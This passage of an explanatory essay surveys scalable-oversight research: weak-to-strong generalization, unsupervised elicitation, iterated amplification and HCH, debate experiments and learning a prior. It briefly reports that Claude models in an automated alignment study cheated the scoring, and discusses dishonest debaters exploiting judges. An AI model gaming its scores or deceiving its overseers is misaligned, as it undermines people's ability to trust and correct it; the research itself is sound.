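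Burns and colleagues warn that their experiments may be too optimistic. Human mistakes may be easier to predict than those of the weak models used as supervisors in the experiments, because a model trained on a vast amount of human writing has already learned to predict what people get wrong. The training text also contained examples of people doing the tested tasks well, whereas no such text exists for tasks beyond human ability.

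*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches similar conclusions mathematically. The teacher's accuracy and calibration limit the student's performance, as does how far training pushes the student to fit the teacher's labels. Under certain assumptions, the student also beats the teacher by at least the amount they disagree. That would be useful, because anyone can measure disagreement without knowing the answers. But this result must depend heavily on the assumptions, since a student that disagreed at random would be worse than its teacher.

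Some labels are also noisy enough that a small imitator can improve on them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trains a small model on 30% of a set of human preferences and uses it to label the rest. Larger models trained on those labels scored 55.8 on average, compared with 53.9 for models trained on the original human labels. Giving more weight to the labels the small model was confident about raised the average to 56.6. Another model, built to predict human preferences, did the scoring, so the test could show that the small model reduced noise but not that it corrected a mistake people generally make.

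In 2026, the AI company Anthropic had its own models look for better weak-to-strong methods. *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two human researchers spent seven days improving earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then raised this to 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. The copies could submit their attempts to a server that scored them against correct answers, so those answers guided the search even though the student model never trained on them. Questions that nobody can check would have no such answers. Anthropic also reports that the models found unexpected ways to cheat the scoring. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production.

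### Eliciting answers without human labels

If people's labels contain systematic mistakes, developers could try doing without them. This is called unsupervised elicitation, and it relies on what a language model has already learned from text. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduce a method called internal coherence maximisation, which looks for a set of labels that make sense together. The score for a set of labels is

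α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label given all the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Suppose the task is to judge whether statements such as "honesty is more harmless than lying" are true. If the model has labelled that one true, it will find it natural to label "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" true as well. Giving every statement the same label would also be very predictable, so the method counts it as a contradiction to say both that honesty is more harmless than lying and that lying is more harmless than honesty.

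The program starts with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score improves, and occasionally if it doesn't. Once the labels are complete, the developers train the model on them. The table compares the trained model's accuracy with the accuracy achieved by training on labels from people or from the benchmark's answer key.

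| Task | Labels used for comparison | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy without external labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to school maths problems | Correct answers | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Telling truths from common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | One person's choice per example | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Telling which of two blog posts a man wrote | Correct answers | 80.5% | 79.7% |

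On the third task, the method beats training on human labels, but the correct answer there is whatever most of four people chose. The human labels were single opinions, so the method's advantage in matching the majority could come entirely from reduced noise.

The blog task is better evidence that a model can outperform people, because the right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion. Human annotators were right only about 60% of the time. There were only five of them, but the model's lead of 20 percentage points is hard to put down to chance. They apparently missed cues that the model had picked up, presumably because it had read far more writing by men and women. Its advantage over them probably came from more data rather than a better prior.

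The questions in the misconceptions task are about mistakes that many people share. But other people have written down the right answers, and the model may have learned to distinguish informed writing from the rest. Wen and colleagues could not inspect the training data of the Llama models they used, so they cannot rule out that it included the benchmark, though they give reasons for thinking this did not explain their results.

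The researchers then used the method to train a production-scale assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it matched a version trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Another Anthropic model did the grading, so this result also depends on how reliable that model's judgements are.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. It treats the pretrained model as a prior and shows that the most coherent set of answers is the one most probable under that prior. When the prior is good, favouring coherent answers keeps the model from fitting a small number of labels too closely. On this account, these methods cannot correct the prior, so a model whose whole picture of a subject is coherent but wrong will produce labels that are also coherent but wrong.

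### When the truth is not what stands out

The intended criterion must also be one the model would naturally apply. Wen and colleagues made up a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. Their method did no better than chance, because nothing the model had learned about poetry pointed to that preference.

More worryingly, the method may find a coherent answer to a different question. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested this with political statements that could be sorted by truth or by left-right leaning. Most methods sorted them by politics even when asked about truth. In maths problems, adding a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions also made the methods less accurate.

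The researchers tried training on easy questions with known answers, combining this with unsupervised methods, and pooling several predictors. Some of these helped, but none worked reliably. Many methods also did worse when nearly all the training examples were of one kind, or when some questions had no objective answer. Most of these tests used a fairly small model, Llama 3.1 8B. A more capable model might represent truth more clearly, but it would also represent what people believe more clearly, so it is hard to say which would stand out more.

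Cunningham suggests that how people phrase a question to a language model might affect the answer. Suppose old astronomical records contain a cycle that no astronomer has noticed, and a model has learned to predict it. If someone asks where Venus will be on 16 June, the model may treat this as a request for an opinion and give the answer an astronomer would give. If the prompt is instead the beginning of a recorded observation, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model may continue with its own prediction, based on the cycle.

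Human writing includes measurements, scores and prices as well as opinions, so a model that imitates it can learn things that none of the writers believed. Such a model could correct even a mistake that everyone shares. However, Cunningham knew of no clear case of a language model beating people because it had a better prior, and his Venus example is hypothetical. These measurements and other records help only with patterns they already contain, so a model cannot use them to decide between hypotheses A and C.

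## Building a stronger judge by iterated amplification

A model that imitates people's answers has few good answers to learn from when a question is too hard for anyone to answer well. Iterated amplification is meant to produce better answers for the model to imitate by letting the person who writes them consult copies of the model.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transport. One person's quick judgement may be poor, and learning from results would mean waiting ten years for each data point. But the person could ask separate copies of a model about building costs, likely passenger numbers and possible problems, then weigh the answers.

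### The training loop

The method repeats four steps.

1. A person receives a question and asks the current model a few smaller questions that would help to answer it.
2. Copies of the model answer the smaller questions.
3. The person combines these answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer straight away. The improved model then becomes the helper in the next round.

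*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model M. Developers keep training M to imitate Amp(M), which improves as M does.

At the start, the model answers at random and can't help, so the person can answer only the easiest questions. The model learns to answer those. The person can then use its answers to handle slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn. The person with helpers stays a little ahead of the model as long as several copies coordinated by a person do better than one copy alone. Christiano and his co-authors stress that the teamwork doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from.

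A person could not take part in every training example, so the developers train a second model to predict how the person splits questions and combines answers. This model then replaces the person most of the time. It should need far fewer examples than a model that learned the whole task from people, because splitting a question is easier than answering it unaided.

The finished model answers a question directly, without first getting answers to smaller ones, and it may use a completely different method from the person's.

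### One forecast through two rounds

The earlier question of whether the European Union would make Serbia a candidate for membership by the end of 2011 can illustrate amplification, using invented numbers. Suppose a person with an hour to answer would say 60%, and the model has already learned to imitate such forecasts.

In the first round, the person asks the model how likely the European Commission is to recommend Serbia, and how likely all the governments are to agree if it does. The model answers 80% and 60%, the same answers the person would have given after an hour on each question. The person multiplies these and gets 48%.

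The developers collect answers to thousands of other questions in the same way, including the two smaller questions. To work out whether every government will agree, the person asks about the two governments that have objections. The model gives one an 80% chance of dropping its objection and the other a 50% chance, so the person answers 40%. In a similar way, the person raises the estimated chance of a recommendation to 90%. The developers then train a new model on all these answers.

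| | Commission recommends Serbia | Every government agrees, if it does | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | | | 60% |
| First round | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Second round | 90% | 40% | 36% |

In the second round, the person asks the same two questions. The new model immediately answers 90% and 40%, and the forecast falls to 36%. The person does no more work than in the first round, but the answers now reflect a further layer of questions.

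If each person asks two questions, a forecast draws on three people's worth of thinking after one round, seven after two and 2,047 after ten. These figures assume that the model imitates perfectly each time. They also assume that the training questions include every kind of smaller question that people ask, since otherwise the model would have to answer kinds of question it had never practised.

### HCH, the limit of the process

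If every round of training worked perfectly and the rounds continued forever, the model would answer like a person who could consult copies of themselves, each of whom could consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

HCH could handle far more data than any person could read. To learn from a million past cases, the person at the top could ask one copy about the first half and another about the second half. Those copies could split their halves again, and after 20 divisions each copy at the bottom would have at most one case to read. The person at the top would see only two short summaries, so the result would depend on whether each copy passed on what mattered.

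HCH is meant to approximate the idealised person from the opening section, who has read everything and thought for as long as necessary. But each copy may have only an hour to think, and copies can share what they learn only by writing it down. Whether a vast number of separate hours can replace one person's years of thought depends on how well people can divide up hard problems.

### Debate as an alternative

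*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another way for people to supervise answers that they could not have produced. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most useful true information, and both models are trained to win.

Irving and his co-authors give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. One model answers Alaska and the other answers Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no reply that it predicts will change the judge's mind. The judge never has to consider every advantage of every destination, because the debate follows a single line of objections. Irving and his co-authors argue that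 debate will favour the truth if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they say has to be tested in each setting.

A judge can settle a question whose answer would take far too long to check in full, such as how many primes there are up to 131,072. Suppose one model gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and a second model identifies such a half. The first model must then divide that half in the same way. After 17 divisions, only one number is in dispute, perhaps 113,327, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

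Irving and his co-authors express this in terms of computational complexity. A judge who can only do quick calculations can answer questions in the class P. If a model offers solutions for the judge to check, the judge can also answer questions in NP, such as finding a route that meets a long list of conditions. A debate with enough rounds and perfect play on both sides could answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

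They describe this as an analogy, since no real model will play perfectly. The original scheme also assumed that the honest model could carry out exponentially long calculations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest model needs to do only a manageable amount of calculation, even if the dishonest model does exponentially more.

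In a first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels, and the debaters revealed pixels to support their answers. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

Forecasts are harder to debate. Irving and his co-authors note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin is never shown. The outcome of Serbia's candidacy was likewise unknown until the end of 2011. Debaters could still point out that a forecast had overlooked a government's objection, and the judge could check this. If the debaters disagreed only about how plausible hypothesis C was, the judge would have to rely on their own prior.

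### What more computation adds

Nobody tells the model in the Serbia example the actual outcome. Its forecast changes only because people have put more thought into it and organised that thought differently. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program described in a later section, improved through a similar loop, but the rules of Go determined who had won each game. In amplification, the only standard is the person's own sense of which questions matter and how the answers fit together.

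People can therefore recognise the improvement as their own. The copies can also read more data than one person could, and asking several of them the same question can reduce noise, but they have the same prior as the person they copy. If that person finds hypothesis C contrived, the copies will too, unless one of them finds an argument that changes the others' minds.

Splitting up a question can also introduce new mistakes. In the Serbia example, the person multiplied 80% by 50%, which is correct only if the two governments decide independently. If both were waiting for the same border dispute to calm down, the chance that both would drop their objections could be as high as 50%, which would make the final forecast 45% instead of 36%. A copy assessing only one government has no reason to notice this, so the person would have to think to ask how likely the second government is to give way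 if the first one does.

### How errors grow in a tree of questions

Suppose each question leads to three smaller ones, and this happens four times, giving 81 questions at the bottom. Each answer at the bottom is right 99% of the time. If the final answer depends on all of them being right, the chance of that is 0.99⁸¹, about 44%. If each of the 40 steps that combine answers is also right 99% of the time, the chance that everything is right falls to about 30%.

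If three copies answer each bottom question and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer would be right 99.97% of the time, and all 81 majority answers would be right about 98% of the time. But if the copies always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help, and the chance that all 81 are right stays at 44%.

Recent work suggests that language models often make the same mistakes when they act as judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at 84 cases in which a specialised judging model was confident and wrong. Language models gave the same wrong answer 96–97% of the time, and the median of three of them did so in at least 82 cases. The official answer may itself have been doubtful in some of these cases. But *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that panels of model judges gain little when their errors are highly correlated.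 Copies of a single model would presumably share even more mistakes.

Errors in the parts do less damage when the final answer does not require every part to be correct. If a forecast is the average of 81 estimates, each typically off by 9 points, the average would typically be off by about 1 point if the errors were independent and about 5 if they had a correlation of 0.3. Trees of questions are therefore most fragile for proofs, programs and other tasks in which one wrong step can ruin the result.

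### Early tests with programs and language models

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested iterated amplification on five artificial tasks. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where a given item would be after up to 63 shuffles. A hand-written program took the person's place and divided up the questions. It could split a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20, with the second starting from the answer to the first.

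The model learned all five tasks. Training required only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas a model trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of those answers. Amplification took somewhat more training steps than direct training and about twice as much computation per question.

Errors built up to some extent. Even with the model's help, the program was slightly less accurate on questions at one level than the model was at the level below, because it needed several correct answers at once. But this did not stop the model from learning. As a precaution, the program answered with a question mark when the smaller answers contradicted each other or did not determine an answer. The developers also moved on to larger problems only once the model could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

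These results show that the loop can work when good ways of dividing a problem are already known. The researchers point out that the results do not show whether people can divide up real problems.

EleutherAI, a research group, tried something similar with GPT-3, an early large language model. EleutherAI's *factored cognition* compares GPT-3's accuracy on nested arithmetic problems when it answered directly with its accuracy when it worked in steps.

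| Levels of nesting | Answering directly | Working in steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 66% |
| 2 | 4% | 39% |
| 3 | 2% | 17% |

Working in steps helped at every level, but accuracy still fell quickly because one wrong step was enough to spoil the answer.

### People working in short, isolated turns

The non-profit Ought ran trials with people. Its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes the aim as finding out whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the work into small pieces for individuals "who don't know the big picture". Ought calls this factored cognition. Its main software, Mosaic, arranged questions in a tree and showed each participant only one part. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who led Ought, confirmed that the early trials were small and used people who already knew about the research.

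*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the best-documented trial, in which 103 volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns at mathematical programming problems. Each read the notes and code left by earlier players, did what they could, and passed the problem to someone who had not seen it. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

In 48 hours of total work, the players started 40 problems and solved four. The longest chain, of 41 players, failed at least partly because of a mistake in a single line of code, which nobody found in their ten minutes. Another answer was wrong by only one part in a hundred million. One participant recalled opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the whole turn to read them. The same person made the most progress when someone had left a self-contained task, such as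 writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays are probably less efficient for inexperienced players. They did not run a proper comparison with people working alone, and 15 of the 40 problems had five players or fewer. A relay also differs from amplification, because each player inherits the whole unfinished problem instead of a separate question.

In January 2020 Ought reported on a trial closer to the original idea. Participants judged single steps of short arguments about film reviews without seeing the review or the other steps. This exposed some of the false arguments, but they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, even in arguments of one to five steps.

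### Summarising books piece by piece

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) applied the idea to a real task. They trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise novels of more than 100,000 words, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. A program cut each book into short passages, the model summarised every passage, and then it summarised groups of those summaries until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts, but at each stage they had to read only the short text given to the model. Collecting the same feedback from people who had read the whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

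Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%, scores that human summaries also sometimes received. Its summaries were much worse than the human ones on average, and they often read like lists of events.

Summaries of whole books got lower ratings than summaries at any single stage, because they accumulated mistakes from every stage. Some mistakes came from missing context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worry about themes that build up through small details, such as growing resentment between two characters. Each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the theme never reaches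 the summary of the whole book.

Today's language models can read a whole novel at once, so this task no longer requires a tree of summaries. The problem would return with any body of data too large for a single model to read.

### Whether the human trials count against amplification

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that these failures were predictable. He compared HCH to an infinite bureaucracy. Most people in real bureaucracies mean well, he wrote, but their organisations still work badly because it is hard to coordinate and to define tasks clearly enough to delegate them. A participant in the relay had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that problems were usually solved when one person ignored them and did everything in a single turn. Wentworth added that amplification needs nearly all hard problems to be divisible, so a few examples that divide well,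 such as production-line work, do not show that it will work.

The participant's account fits the general pattern of Goldhaber and Evans's results, though they describe one problem on which players quickly built on each other's work and got the right answer.

One person replied to Wentworth that economists explain most of the inefficiency of organisations by their members' conflicting interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked in companies of about 20 people who mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. He also thought that a false but catchy message might spread up the tree, even if every copy was honest, because each found it worth passing on.

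Another reply was that a good way of working together takes a lot of effort to develop, but once one copy of a model has learned it, all of them have, whereas each new member of a human organisation must learn it separately. Wentworth accepted this, though he thought that if so much depended on it, researchers should test it on people first. The same commenter said that he had predicted the relay's poor results before it began, and that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases. If so, the results should not much change the minds of people who were already optimistic.

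The replies seem right that office politics would matter less and that ten-minute turns by beginners are a harsh test. They do less to answer the worry about lost context. The model misread *Pride and Prejudice* because the information it needed was in another part of the tree, not because of office politics. Longer turns and better questions would make such mistakes rarer, but somebody has to know which context matters before they can pass it on. A later section considers whether some expert intuition cannot be divided up at all.

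### Recent experiments with debate

Newer experiments have tested debate with much stronger models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model, the proposer, answer a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argue for its answer. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison version, the judge heard only the proposer. The last column gives the change in a score out of 100 that weights right and wrong answers equally.

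| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 |

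In the three successful pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input that the critic said would break a program. In the other two, the critic was only about as good as the judge, and the judge checked the proposed answer much less often after a critic had commented. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a critic can help only if it notices things the judge would miss and the judge can confirm them.

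The critic's first statement provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is somewhat discouraging, because the original argument for debate depends on a long exchange of objections. However, these models had not been trained to debate each other, and models that had been might make better use of the later rounds.

Elasky and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which found that debate helped most when only the debaters could see the evidence, such as a long passage, and less when the judge could see it too. A person who cannot read all of D is in the first situation, which is a reason for some optimism about using debate for forecasts. However, Elasky and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues in which debate did better than the other supervision methods tested, but every method became less reliable as the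 supervised model grew stronger.

Not every kind of debate helps. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested a method in which several model judges discuss an answer before deciding, and found that every version did worse than judging without discussion.

Human judges can also be swayed by how a debater argues. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to identify the culprit in detective stories after reading a debate between two models. When one side used manipulative rhetoric, verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers selected debates in which the rhetoric had already swayed at least one language model, so such rhetoric may have a smaller effect on average. Only one side used it in each debate,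 and two models both trained to win might partly cancel out each other's influence.

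## Judging a body of beliefs too large for one person to read

Christiano proposes going beyond the human level by replacing the few pages of Z with something like a library of important facts and useful rules of thumb. Nobody could read it all, so people would rely on amplification or debate both to judge how plausible Z is, which gives Prior(Z), and to forecast particular questions from Z, which gives f(y|x, Z).

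Suppose the question is whether the European Union will accept a new candidate by the end of the year. Two models debate what to predict, taking everything in Z as true. One cites a passage about how often governments miss their own deadlines, and the other cites a passage about how they behave just before elections. The human judge reads these two passages and hardly anything else in Z.

In principle, people could skip Z and use amplification to consult D directly, dividing it among copies of a model as in HCH. But they would have to repeat this for every forecast, so a billion past cases and a thousand new questions would require a trillion readings. Barnes argues that debate could match the full scheme only by including branches as large as D, which she considers a ridiculous amount of computation. Z is meant to store the lessons of D so that people don't have to extract them again for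 each forecast.

One reader worried that a large Z might contain patterns that look nothing like human writing but improve the forecasts. Christiano replied that Z would still serve only to help a person, now with machine help, make forecasts. He compared the assisted person to the programming language of a universal prior, and Z to a program written in it. The hope is that an assisted person, like a good programming language, will favour sensible hypotheses.

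### Storing and searching a library

Christiano thinks text can express whatever Z needs to contain, since debate and amplification would not work anyway if it couldn't. But the text might have to be trillions of words long, far larger than the model f. He therefore suggests having a second model, M, write parts of Z on request. In the simplest version, M receives a number i and outputs the i-th word of Z.

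He doubts that one long string of words would work, and prefers a library arranged as a tree. Each entry refers to slightly simpler entries, and so on down to passages that a person can read directly. If every entry refers to ten simpler ones, there are a trillion entries twelve steps below the top, but someone following a single line of inquiry down from the top reads only 13 entries. M never has to produce the whole tree, because it unpacks only one entry at a time.

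The scheme also has to search for the best library, and f cannot take all of M as its input. Christiano's solution is to have M generate different libraries depending on a compact code z, which we can think of as a list of numbers. Strictly, each code stands for a probability distribution over libraries. The procedure has three steps.

1. Developers use iterated amplification to train M to write the sort of libraries that people with machine help would propose.
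2. They use amplification or debate to train f(y|x, z) and Prior(z). Whenever someone needs to consult the library, M writes the relevant passage from z.
3. A computer searches for the code z* that gets the highest score, calculated as in the basic scheme but with z in place of Z.

Searching over numbers may be much easier than searching over words. But the search now ends with a code nobody can read, and the readable library exists only in the sense that M would write any part of it when asked. Christiano calls training M an open problem in itself.

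The search for the highest-scoring z might also find codes that score well because of mistakes in f or Prior, so people would have to keep checking the highest-scoring codes. Image classifiers have a similar weakness to adversarial examples, which are images with small alterations that cause a model to mislabel them. Another reader asked whether a classifier trained by Christiano's method would still be vulnerable to them, and Christiano said it would, for the same reason that existing classifiers are.

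### Why forecasting needs a few passages and the prior needs them all

Using a large body of beliefs, Z, to make one forecast looks manageable, because a person needs only the relevant parts. *Notes on Learning the Prior*, by Spencer Becker-Kahn, compares it to looking something up on Wikipedia. To label a photograph of a dog, for example, a person needs only the descriptions of breeds that look similar. If one debater cites a passage that another passage contradicts, the opponent can point out the contradiction.

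Judging how plausible Z is as a whole differs from judging its statements one at a time, because Prior(Z) depends on all of them together. The most direct reading of Prior(Z) is the probability that every statement in Z is true. If Z contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely, that probability is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. If the 1,000 statements are all rewordings of one statement, it is 99%. A person who judged each statement perfectly but misjudged how the statements depend on one another could therefore be wrong about Z by a factor of more than 20,000.

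A mistake of this size might not matter if D is large. It comes to about 10 points on the logarithmic scale the search uses. In the earlier example, the better of the two texts gained 0.29 points with each question, so 35 questions would make up the difference. But the possible mistake grows with the size of the library. For a billion statements it is about 10 million points, which would take about 35 million such questions to make up. And where two libraries fit D equally well, as hypotheses A and C do, even a small mistake in the prior could determine which one scores higher.

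Asking people only which of two versions of Z is more plausible doesn't help much, because if the versions differ by one added statement, the comparison still depends on how probable that statement is given everything else in the library. For example, "governments usually keep their promises on enlargement" adds almost no risk of error to a library that already implies it, but a great deal to one that implies the opposite.

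Requiring every statement in the library to be true would not work either, because a single false one would reduce Prior(Z) to zero. In *Learning the smooth prior* (2022), Irving suggests attaching probabilities to the statements so that the library can express uncertainty. People would then have to say how those uncertainties are related, which is the same problem again.

### Statements that shade into one another

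Irving, who worked at DeepMind and had helped devise debate, wrote most of *Learning the smooth prior* in January 2021. It also contains an exchange with his colleague Rohin Shah and comments by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Irving's main example starts with four sentences about huskies. The first describes a husky as a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. The other three make small changes, such as replacing "large" with "big" or "looks quite like a wolf" with "closely related to wolves". A fifth sentence says that tomatoes are usually red.

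Suppose each sentence has a 90% chance of being true. The four husky sentences are almost always all true or all false, so the chance that all four are true is still about 90%. Adding the tomato sentence lowers it to about 81%. Someone who treated all five as independent would get 59%. With 1,000 versions of the husky sentence, the same mistake would give a probability of almost zero.

Sorting the sentences into two groups, huskies and tomatoes, could avoid the mistake here, but there is no natural place to divide them. Language models represent sentences as points in a continuous space, with a path between any two points. Along the path from huskies to tomatoes, each sentence is closely related to the next, even though the sentences at the two ends are unrelated.

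Such paths exist in practice. Becker-Kahn cites an experiment in which Bowman and colleagues generated sentences along them. Nearly all the sentences were grammatical, and neighbouring ones often shared a topic. The results were messier than Irving's example. On one path, "i can't do it" came directly before "i can do it". Because these contradict each other, a library that contained both, without probabilities attached, would have a prior of zero.

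Irving first considered assuming that each statement depends directly on only a few others. The husky sentences rule this out, because a model can produce any number of near-copies of a statement. He then suggested a looser condition, the n-way assumption, under which people could work out the probability of all of Z from the probabilities of every group of n statements, for some small n. He said he did not know how to do this calculation or state the condition precisely.

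Some quantities do behave this way. If a set of measurements follows a joint normal distribution, their averages and covariances determine the whole distribution, however many measurements there are. People seem to rely on something similar when they judge a whole book, since they usually defend their verdict with arguments that involve only a few of its claims at a time. Irving points out that this leaves us open to a kind of lying with statistics. Someone could pick claims that look independent but aren't, and use them to make the book seem much less probable than it is.

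### What small groups of statements leave out

Becker-Kahn uses a fair four-sided die to show that the n-way assumption cannot be literally true. The first statement is that the die shows 1 or 2, and the second is that it shows 1 or 3. The table gives three possible third statements. The first two are Becker-Kahn's, and the last is a small variation on them.

| Third statement | Chance that it is true | Chance that both statements in any pair are true | Chance that all three are true |
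|---|---|---|---|
| The die shows 2 or 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| The die shows 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The die shows 1 or 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The pairs have the same probabilities in every row, but in the first row the three statements cannot all be true. A dishonest debater could therefore cite the pairs as evidence that an impossible set of claims was quite likely. Becker-Kahn's version compares the first two rows, where a careful judge could still notice that the third statement is less probable on its own in the second row. The last row removes that clue because it matches the first in the probability of every single statement and every pair, yet the chance that all three are true is 0 in the first row and 1/4 in the last.

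Checking larger groups of statements only postpones the problem. Suppose we toss ten fair coins. The first ten statements are that coin 1 lands heads, coin 2 lands heads, and so on. The eleventh is either that the number of heads is even or that it is odd. In both versions, any ten of the eleven statements have a probability of 1/1,024 of all being true. But all eleven can be true only in the "even" version. A judge who knew only the probabilities for groups of ten could not tell whether all eleven could be true together.

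These examples are artificial, but ordinary beliefs can have the same structure. A city may have enough money for any two of three projects it has promised, but not for all three. Each project looks likely, and so does each pair, but a forecast that assumes all three will go ahead is wrong. A person could find this problem by asking about the budget. It would be harder to find if it involved fifty statements scattered across a library and nobody knew which fifty.

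### Debating the probability of a whole library

Shah thought ordinary debate could estimate Prior(Z). In his example, one model gives Z a probability of 10⁻³⁰, with 10⁻¹³ for the first half and 10⁻¹⁷ for the second half given the first. The other model puts the second half at 10⁻¹¹, which would make the total 10⁻²⁴. They then split the disputed half and continue until they disagree about a single sentence, which a person judges.

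Irving objected that this works only if the person can judge the last sentence by considering one or two statements, so the procedure depends on a version of the n-way assumption. The person actually has to judge how probable the sentence is given all the rest of Z. Shah replied that the debaters could treat the rest of Z as a large reference work and quote from it, as they would in any other debate. He asked whether ordinary debate wouldn't also be impossible if they couldn't do this.

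Irving answered that people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. Neither he nor Shah could describe what a debate about Prior(Z) would look like. Irving took this as some evidence that no workable version exists, or at least that finding one would take effort.

His caution seems justified. Suppose a sentence has even odds on its own, and 1,000 other passages in Z each raise its odds by half a percent. Together they multiply the odds by about 147, which raises the probability from 50% to over 99%. A debater could correctly say that no single passage makes a material difference and wrongly conclude that Z makes none. The opponent could not refute that conclusion by quoting two or three passages. A summary might work, but the judge would have to trust it. The next section returns to arguments whose flaws take too much work to find.

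Shah saw three possible ways to deal with the failures of the n-way assumption:

- show that debaters cannot exploit them, or stop debaters from doing so;
- accept a slightly wrong prior, on the grounds that it won't matter in practice;
- increase n as the models become more intelligent, so that they are unlikely to find a deceptive argument.

Accepting a slightly wrong prior is risky in cases like A and C, which D cannot settle.

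Irving favoured a softer form of the first answer, though he said the whole scheme might not work. He did not think a clever enough model would always be able to exploit an assumption that is only approximately true. For example, computers round off numbers, but some methods have a proven limit on the error this can cause, and no model, however clever, can find an input that exceeds it. If researchers understood how the n-way assumption fails, they might be able to set a similar safety margin. People could then admit uncertainty about questions outside it, provided that enough useful questions remained.

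No such margin is known for beliefs about the world. Without one, developers would have to choose between a Z small enough for people to judge, which limits the forecasts, and a larger Z whose prior might no longer reflect what people find plausible.

### Contradictions between separate debates

Irving had expected the best version of Christiano's scheme to become ordinary debate with cross-examination, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent to expose contradictions. He changed his mind while writing because he realised that judging Z as a whole could reveal mistakes that no single debate would.

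He illustrates this with a long loop of related statements, of which any one debate covers only a short stretch. A dishonest model can claim that whichever stretch is being debated is highly probable. For example, many rivals of hypothesis C say that a trend will break, each on a different date. If a model gives each of 100 dates a 5% chance and every debate considers only one or two of them, each claim may be accepted. But the chances add up to 500%, which is impossible because the trend can have only one first break. A procedure that sampled dates from the whole range could estimate the total and push the probabilities down.

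Irving takes another example from the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, while a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it doesn't. Whether or not he is right, a model could recommend stimulus in one debate and a higher minimum wage in another without contradicting itself within either debate.

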